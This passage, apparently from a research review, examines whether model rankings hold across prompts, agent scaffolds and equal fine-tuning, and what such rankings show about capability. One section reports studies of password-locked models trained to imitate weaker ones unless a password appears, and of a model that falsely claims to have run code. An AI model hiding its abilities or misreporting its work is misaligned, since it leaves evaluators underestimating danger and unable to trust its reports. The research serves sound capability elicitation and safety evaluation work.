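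Adjusting for the number of parameters lowers the figure to about 95%, leaving 5% for interaction and noise. If the 20 scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, that 5% would amount to about 3.4 points per score, and switching scaffolds would typically change the gap between two models by nearly 7 points. The top thirty submissions span only 8.8 points, so a formula can fit this well and still miss interactions large enough to reorder the leading models.

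The paper directly tested whether the gap between two scaffolds depends on the model. Each test compared two scaffolds with each of two models. In six of the nine tests, the difference between the two gaps was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. For example, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the epam-ai-run scaffold solved 95 more of the 500 tasks than SWE-agent did, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it solved only 51 more, a difference of 44 tasks.

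That example is less reliable than it looks, because the lead of 95 tasks is an average over three submissions of epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The submissions were made on different dates and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

| epam-ai-run submission | Lead over SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lead, Claude Sonnet 4 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30 | 51 | −21 |
| Middle | 109 | 51 | +58 |
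| Highest | 146 | 51 | +95 |

Whether the interaction is positive or negative depends on which submission is used. The significance tests account for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains, but not for changes to a scaffold between submissions.

In two other tests, the scaffold that scored higher depended on the model. Agentless and epam-ai-run swapped ranks between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with an interaction of 15.1 points. The gap between the two models must therefore also have changed by 15.1 points from one scaffold to the other, but the same model may have led in both. The paper doesn't report whether any models swapped ranks.

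The benchmark is no longer very informative about the newest models. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) ranking for 1 September, the top three models score between 96.2% and 97.0%, all with the same simple scaffold, so a better scaffold could add at most 4 points.

### Did the models fall together on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard?

Some of the largest reported scaffold effects come from one small table. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite drops of 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 for GPT-5 and nearly 48 for o4-mini. These figures come from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which was built to run models on nine agent benchmarks under consistent conditions. Its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page covers 50 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and compares SWE-agent with a generalist scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues designed to work across benchmarks.

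| Model | SWE-agent | Generalist | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61% | 42% | 19 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 54% | 6% | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 34% | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% | 24 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 2% | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 2% | 22 |

Among the three models in the citation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stays first, but o4-mini goes from four tasks ahead of GPT-5 to three behind. Across all eight models, 4 of the 28 pairs reverse order and 3 are tied in one scaffold, which gives a Kendall's tau-b of 0.64.

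All eight models scored lower with the generalist than with SWE-agent, but the drops varied widely. The four Claude models led the three OpenAI models by an average of 9 points with SWE-agent and 27 with the generalist. The gap also widened in log-odds, so low scores alone don't explain it. The largest change was between o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. With SWE-agent, o4-mini was two tasks ahead, which could easily be luck, but with the generalist it was 14 tasks behind, a gap too large to be luck.

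Most of these scores come from a single run, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% in one of its two SWE-agent runs and 68% in the other, so small reversals in this table mean little. The models' scores span 44 points with SWE-agent and 40 with the generalist, which contradicts Zhang, Xu and colleagues' description of the drops as much larger than the spread between models in either scaffold.

Despite its collapse on software repairs, o4-mini can use the generalist scaffold. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, the leaderboard's pages list o4-mini Low at 58% and Claude Opus 4 at 30% with the same scaffold, the opposite order. The OpenAI models' failure seems to come from something specific to using this scaffold for software repairs. Scores of 2% and 6% from models that solve about half the tasks elsewhere suggest a fault in the interface, though the scores alone can't confirm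 it.

Kapoor and colleagues found that scaffolds designed for one benchmark beat the generalist scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. One of the exceptions on CORE-Bench Hard reversed the order of two models. With the specialised scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 High solved 20 of the 45 tasks and o4-mini High solved 12. With the generalist scaffold, Claude solved 13 and o4-mini solved 16.

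### How well scaffolds agree about models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used the leaderboard's data to estimate how well two scaffolds would agree about the same models on the same tasks. The data cover 29,923 runs, and the study counts each reasoning setting as a separate model. Its measure, inter-scaffold reliability, is

(*M* + *T*/*n*) / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *S* + *E*/*n*)

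Here *n* is the number of tasks, and the other terms are variances on the log-odds scale. *M* is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, *T* is the variance from the interaction between models and tasks, *S* is the variance from the interaction between models and scaffolds, and *E* is the remaining variance. With many tasks, the formula approaches *M*/(*M* + *S*), so it is near 1 when models keep their relative positions in every scaffold and near 0 when those positions depend mostly on the scaffold.

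The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. If the effects follow a bell curve, each estimate implies an expected share of pairs of models that reverse order when the scaffold changes, though it isn't a rank correlation.

| Benchmark | Reliability | 95% interval | Implied share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 0.15 | 0.004 to 0.58 | 45% (30% to 50%) |
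| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.85 | 0.63 to 0.95 | 18% (10% to 28%) |

In the Stanford comparison of prompting methods, 13 of 105 model pairs (12%) reversed order on single benchmarks when each model went from the baseline to its best prompt. Scaffolds probably reorder models more on Online Mind2Web than prompts did in that study. On CORE-Bench Hard, the figure for scaffolds is compatible with the Stanford figure for prompts. The comparison is loose because the Stanford study used six well-separated models, while Hardy and colleagues include several settings of the same model, whose scores are likely to be close.

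The intervals are wide because the leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark. Online Mind2Web has two, BrowserUse and SeeAct, so the estimate of how scaffolds differ in general rests on a single comparison. Kapoor and colleagues had already noticed that Claude models did better with BrowserUse, which automates a web browser, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

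Adding tasks can't solve this problem. On Online Mind2Web, infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of a ranking of models only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the interaction between model and scaffold would remain. Averaging the ranking over about 17 scaffolds would raise its reliability to 0.75, by the paper's formula. Rankings of particular pairs of model and scaffold are already very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99 across the nine benchmarks, so a buyer who will use the same pair can rely on them.

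Hardy and colleagues found no clear answer on whether models or scaffolds affect overall success more. They found an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models in which tasks they help solve. Two scaffolds can therefore have similar total scores while succeeding on different tasks.

### Measuring the interaction directly

Leaderboards have many missing combinations. Wang and colleagues avoided this by running five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four areas of work, the variance in scores divided as follows:

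| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 58% |
| Harness | 12% |
| Interaction | 12% |
| Variation between runs | 18% |

Only the interaction can produce lasting changes in the gaps between models. Its share of the variance, 12%, is an overestimate because averaging three runs leaves some noise in each score. Based on the variation between runs, noise alone would add about 6% of the variance to the interaction. The true interaction is therefore small compared with the differences between these models, though it can still reorder models with close scores.

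The scores on MedMemory, which has 23 questions about long patient histories, show this. Three of the five models appear here, with scores in per cent.

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroClaw | 67 | 49 | 36 |
| OpenClaw | 83 | 57 | 51 |
| Hermes | 78 | 57 | 68 |
| Codex | 86 | 77 | 68 |
| Claude Code | 86 | 78 | 80 |

Qwen ranks first in every harness. Gemma leads GPT-OSS by up to 13 points in three harnesses and trails it by up to 11 in two. With 23 questions, either lead could be due to chance.

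As with prompts, much of the apparent change in a model's ability between harnesses came from runs that produced no answer. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. With Qwen, for instance, ZeroClaw hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 runs on clinical calculations. On questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

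Wang and colleagues then built their own harness and switched off one part at a time. The table gives approximate success rates on 24 browser tasks, calculated from the reported changes.

| Version of the harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 44% | 18% | 26 |
| No summaries of old steps | 5% | 1% | 4 |
| No planning tool | 44% | 0% | 44 |
| Tools hidden behind search | 44% | 3% | 41 |

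Without summaries, the record of past steps outgrew the space allowed for it and most runs ended early, so both models failed and the gap between them nearly vanished. Without the planning tool, GPT-OSS gave up after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5, while Qwen's success rate didn't change. One part of a scaffold can therefore narrow a gap while another widens it, but the models' order never changed here.

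### Tests that are too small to show a reversal

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Each model attempted the same 15 retail tasks once in each scaffold.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
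| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The few-shot scaffold, which includes demonstrations in the prompt, increased Sonnet's lead over Haiku from 6.7 points to 20, or from one task to three. But when the researchers reran Sonnet with the tool-calling scaffold, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11, a difference as large as the change in its lead. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one scaffold and came last in another, but none of the differences they tested between scaffolds was statistically significant. There is also some doubt about the demonstrations, because Kapoor and colleagues found that those for τ-bench's airline tasks included examples from the test itself, though this experiment used the retail tasks.

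Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three newer models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and tested each combination twice on 100 SWE-bench tasks.

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| Improved | 58.5% | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Full | 63.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% |

Six of the nine comparisons are reversals, the most possible, since each pair of models can reverse in at most two of its three comparisons. But three equally good models would average 4.5 reversals by chance. No gap in the table exceeds 5 points, and with 100 tasks the standard error of a gap would be about 4 points if only one of the two models succeeded on a fifth of the tasks. The full harness raised every model's score by 8.5 to 13 points over the minimal one, but the reversals show little more than that the models were nearly tied.

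A scaffold can also create a tie by doing the work for the models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues studied ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service and removes duplicates. The standard scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On one task, all seven models submitted identical, perfect data. When the models had to perform those steps themselves, four still scored 100%, GPT-4o scored 40%, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

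## What does a stable ranking show about capability?

Suppose model A beats model B under every prompt in a careful study, by more than chance could explain. Whether A is the more capable model still depends on what a capability is, and on how the models would do on prompts that nobody tried.

### What it means to have a capability

A benchmark score records how a model did on certain questions under a certain prompt. A capability is supposed to extend beyond those questions and that prompt. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability, following psychological testing, as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. The paper contrasts this with accuracy on one mix of benchmark questions, which often predicts little about performance on new questions.

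*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. In the paper's example, a prompt that asks for a professional translation from French is reasonable, but one that includes a French dictionary is not.

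The good answers also have to come from doing the task. A model that has memorised a benchmark can get every question right without being able to solve a new one. Evaluators can test for this by changing the questions. If a model works out the cafeteria problem instead of recalling the answer, its answer should change when the cafeteria buys 7 apples instead of 6, and stay the same when the apples become pears.

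Success under a standard prompt is a single score. It differs from success under some reasonable prompt, which is the highest score over all reasonable prompts, including those nobody has written yet.

A stable ranking settles part of the question. If model A beats model B under every prompt tried, A also has the higher best score and the higher average across those prompts. For example, if B's best score is 70%, A scored above 70% under the same prompt, so A's best score must also be above 70%.

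The argument doesn't extend to prompts outside the study, and B might beat A under one of them. Ten rewordings of one instruction are weak evidence about how the models would rank with examples, written reasoning or tools. A fault shared by every prompt in a study can also produce a stable order by itself. In Manik and Wang's tests, Phi-4 Reasoning came last under all three methods, largely because all three left it too little room to finish its answers.

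### Choosing a model and judging a danger

A ranking can stay the same across all the prompts in a study even if every prompt leads to an underestimate of what the models can do. For example, model A could score higher than model B on every prompt, while both are capable of far more than the study found.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in the study | 30% | 20% |
| Score with the best possible elicitation | 80% | 65% |

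The study ranked A and B correctly, so anyone who used it to choose between them made the right choice. But it could mislead a developer if the benchmark measures a dangerous ability and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can score above 50%. Both models can, but neither did in the study, so the results would wrongly suggest that neither needs the safeguards.

Choosing between two models depends on which one scores higher, so an error that lowers both scores by the same amount doesn't affect the choice. The same error can still make a model appear to fall short of a capability threshold that it actually crosses, because that judgment depends on the model's own score.

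Researchers widely accept that tests show only the minimum that a model can do. The usual reason, given in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), is that a claim that a model can't do something is only as good as the effort to make it succeed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about only one testing configuration. It cites METR's tests, in which post-training mattered about as much to GPT-4's success rate as the step up from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

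Two minimums don't establish an order, either. If A can score at least 30% and B at least 20%, B may still be the more capable model. A model's shortfall is the difference between its measured score and its potential score. The study ranks the two models correctly only if B's shortfall exceeds A's by less than 10 points. In the table, A falls short by 50 points and B by 45, so the order holds. Shortfalls are probably similar for two models that one developer trained similarly. They could be very different if the evaluator spent weeks adapting the prompts to A.

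Measuring a model's level of capability well requires a different kind of test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that evaluators need large samples to estimate average performance, but need best-case performance to find the limit of what an agent can do. Finding that limit means giving the agent enough resources to get around incidental failures, and letting a person step in when a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken server stops it. A few long attempts with this help can reveal an ability that a low average over hundreds of unaided attempts would hide. But they are a poor basis for ranking models, because one agent may have received more help than another.

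A stable ranking can still save a safety evaluator some work. If the stronger of two models stays far below a threshold after intensive elicitation, the weaker one probably stays far below it too. This inference fails if the model that looks weaker has an ability that the tests didn't bring out.

### Preparation for the test

Some models do well because their training resembled the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, since it can happen without leaked test questions. A developer may add question-and-answer exercises to the training text, or choose the mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to training at altitude, which better prepared runners for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level.

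They tested 56 base models, which had not yet received training to follow instructions, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. About half the battle in such a comparison is allowing for size, so they fitted this formula:

accuracy = chance level + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

*C* is the compute used in training, and *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above chance. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. *θ* is the average lead of the newer models over older ones with the same training compute, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

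Next, they fine-tuned every model, training each one further on a narrower set of examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models gained much more than newer ones, and the newer models' lead fell to half a point on both benchmarks, a difference that is not statistically significant.

The lead also depended on the format. It appeared when the prompt listed the options and asked for a letter, but not with cloze scoring, which never shows the model the options together.

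| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, multiple choice | Cloze | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 points | Not significant | Not significant |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 points | Not significant | Not significant |
| HellaSwag | 11 points | Not significant | Not significant |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they know more. An evaluator who tried twenty wordings of a multiple-choice prompt would probably have found the newer models ahead under all of them. Their ranking would have been stable, but it would have reflected practice with the format.

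The paper also recreated the effect by fine-tuning a set of older models and comparing them with unmodified copies. The fine-tuned versions led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and the lead disappeared when both groups received further training on the same data.

The newer models' advantage may still have been real despite these results. A model that learned arithmetic from exercises in its training text can do arithmetic, and someone who uses it without further training benefits. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems may also have closed the gap by teaching the older models what the newer ones already knew. Equal fine-tuning compares what models can do after further training, which is the relevant comparison for base models because people rarely use them without adapting them first.

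### Agreement between benchmarks after equal training

If preparation distorts rankings, and models have been prepared for different tests, rankings from different benchmarks should disagree, and equal preparation should make them agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks. They ranked the models on each benchmark, then fine-tuned each model on that benchmark's training questions and ranked them again.

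| Average Kendall's tau | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs of models. Ignoring ties, an average tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank roughly 440 of those pairs in opposite orders, on average. At 0.76, the number falls to about 220.

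Tau here measures agreement across benchmarks, not across prompts. Zhang and colleagues used zero-shot prompts for every model throughout and didn't test whether equal fine-tuning makes a ranking more stable across prompts. It might, because fine-tuning teaches every model the same answer format, and many of the reversals between prompts came from formats that suited only some models. But a ranking can be identical under twenty prompts on GSM8K and quite different on another mathematics benchmark, or it can agree across benchmarks and still change with the prompt.

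To check whether the fine-tuning recipe itself created the common order, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted recent text from Wikipedia and two other websites before any fine-tuning. For base models, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average tau of 0.78), so most of the order existed before fine-tuning. For models trained to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues expected this lower agreement because instruction training tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

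After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Models with more of this factor had generally used more training compute, which suggests that the harmonised ranking reflects general strength. However, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference, and rank correlations tend to be high when models differ this much in size. Some of the improvement may also have come from the smallest models, because models that score near chance rank in almost random order and fine-tuning may have raised their scores above chance. The result is weaker evidence of how to order a few leading models of similar size.

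Equal fine-tuning is also hard to apply to the leading models. Some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models, and many benchmarks no longer come with training questions.

### Reinforcement learning in place of training data

Results after "equal" fine-tuning still depend on the choice of data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset, so an evaluator who fine-tunes may only be replacing the choice of prompt with a choice of training data.

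Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It needs only one question with a known answer:

1. The model practises on that question, with a reward for getting it right. This mainly teaches it the expected format.
2. The model answers each of the remaining benchmark questions 32 times. The program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for giving it, without looking at the real answers.
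3. The evaluator scores the trained model against the real answers.

The first step can be essential. Without it, one small model that was being trained to diagnose patients answered "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its replies, because repeating one answer made its replies consistent with each other.

With this training, the rank correlation (rho) between GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics benchmarks with different answer formats, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Choosing a different practice question changed accuracy on the MATH problems by less than a point. Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the MATH problems and tested them on the other half. The models did nearly as well on that half, so they weren't just fitting the questions they had practised on.

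The method changed the apparent value of reasoning training even more. In published scores, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training averaged 27 points above the original. After Wang and Heckel applied their method to all of them, the gap almost disappeared. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, kept its lead.

A smaller comparison shows why the exact size of these changes is uncertain. The two rows give the accuracy of two versions of Llama 3.2 3B on the 500 MATH problems.

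| Model | Published score | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| After reasoning training (Oat-Zero) | 50.0% | 46.3% |

The first model gained 40 points from one known answer and its own majority votes. It can't have learned much mathematics from them, so it probably already had most of what it needed. But the second model scored lower after more training, which suggests that the published scores came from somewhat different test conditions. Part of the narrowing of the gap from 49 points to 6 may therefore be due to those conditions rather than to preparation.

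Wang and Heckel's interpretation also assumes that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) challenges the common view that this training only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already reach. But the paper describes the abilities it uncovers as "already present but dormant", so even researchers who report that training expanded what a model can do may not think it taught the model anything new.

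### Ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal

A model may also be stronger than it looks under every ordinary prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a fairly strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An evaluator without the password would rank it alongside the weaker model under any ordinary wording, so the ranking would be stable but would understate the model's capability.

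The researchers then tried to recover the models' hidden ability without using the password. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

- **Good examples:** When the task involved writing a long answer, fine-tuning on a few good solutions, and often on just one, recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries so little information.
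- **Transfer:** Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also brought back performance on other kinds.
- **Poor examples:** With examples from a weaker model, performance rose above that model's own level but often stayed well below the hidden level.
- **No good examples:** Reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability when the researchers could tell good answers from bad ones, provided the model's first attempts weren't too poor.

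Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples, which is a serious limitation for evaluating the strongest models. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a later study with similar models, found that fine-tuning worked best. Few-shot prompting and prefilling (writing the start of the model's reply for it) worked moderately well, and directly altering the model's internal activity did not work.

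Nobody has shown that ordinary models hide abilities this thoroughly. Greenblatt and colleagues used artificial cases partly because researchers knew of only a few natural ones. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence, but about behaviours rather than abilities. Using their test prompts, Kane, Jiao and colleagues found no sign that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claims to have run code, although another team's large-scale search had found prompts that make it do so.

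Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of this behaviour while letting only 5% of the trainable parameters change. The behaviour reached 64% of its level when all of them could change. For two behaviours that the large search hadn't found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. The difference disappeared when too few parameters could change for the model to learn any of the behaviours, and when all of them could change, because it then learned them all. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

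### Telling hidden ability from new learning

Fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. How much of the model has to change is a useful clue. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measured how much of the gain from full fine-tuning remained when only a few randomly chosen parameters could change. Training 10 to 100 parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, recovered up to half of the gain, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters could plausibly switch on an existing skill, but it's hard to see how they could store a new one.

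*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a measure of how much a model learns in training. The measure is the area between the curve of the model's error on the training examples, in bits, and the error that remains on new data. Suppose the error starts at 2 bits per example and ends at 0.5. If it drops to 0.5 after one example, the area is 1.5 bits. If it falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the area is about 750 bits, although the final performance is the same. The quick drop suggests that the model already had the ability. Using this measure, *Bits That Count* (2026) finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it, and that a few bits from a single example are often enough for a model to reach much of its maximum performance.

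Another way to tell the two apart is to give several models the same small amount of training. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on solutions written by DeepSeek R1. Just 29 solutions greatly improved the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning, while the 7-billion and 1.5-billion versions gained little or got worse. If the solutions alone had taught reasoning, the smaller models should have benefited too, so the larger model's improvement must have depended partly on something it already had.

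Equal training widened the gap between the large model and the small ones, so the standard prompts had understated the large model's ability by more. The ranking was still correct in this case, but only because the model whose ability was most understated was already ahead.

### Which score to report

The choice of score depends on what the reader will do with it.

| Score | Question it answers |
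|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | Which model will do best for someone who uses this prompt? |
| Average over prompts | Which model will do best for people whose wording varies? |
| Best prompt for each model | How well can each model do with the prompts found so far? |
| Equal fine-tuning | Which model will do best after the same training for the task? |

Testing models with one fixed prompt suits a company whose software always sends the same instructions, provided the prompt is the company's own. An average over many prompts, such as the one Mizrahi and colleagues report, is useful to the maker of a public chatbot if the test prompts resemble what users write. Results from a hundred formal paraphrases are weak evidence of how a model will handle hurried messages with typing errors.

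Comparing models using the best prompt for each suits a buyer who has time to adapt the prompt. This comparison also comes closest to the definition of having a capability, though each score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do. Comparing models after equal fine-tuning suits a team that will train whichever model it picks. A team that plans to use the model unchanged could choose badly from that ranking, because a model that does well after fine-tuning may be poor at the task before it.

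When one model leads under every prompt tried, the first three scores give the same order but can show different leads. A model might lead by 12 points under the standard prompt and by 2 when each model has its best prompt. A buyer comparing a cheap model with an expensive one needs to know which of those figures applies. Publishing the score for each prompt separately lets readers calculate all three scores.

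None of the four scores is designed for deciding whether a model is dangerous. A fair comparison treats models equally, but a safety evaluator should use whatever brings out the most from each model, even if that means a month of work on one and a week on another. If outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model, as they can when its weights are public, the evaluator should fine-tune it too, because some abilities may appear only after a little cheap training that outsiders could also do.
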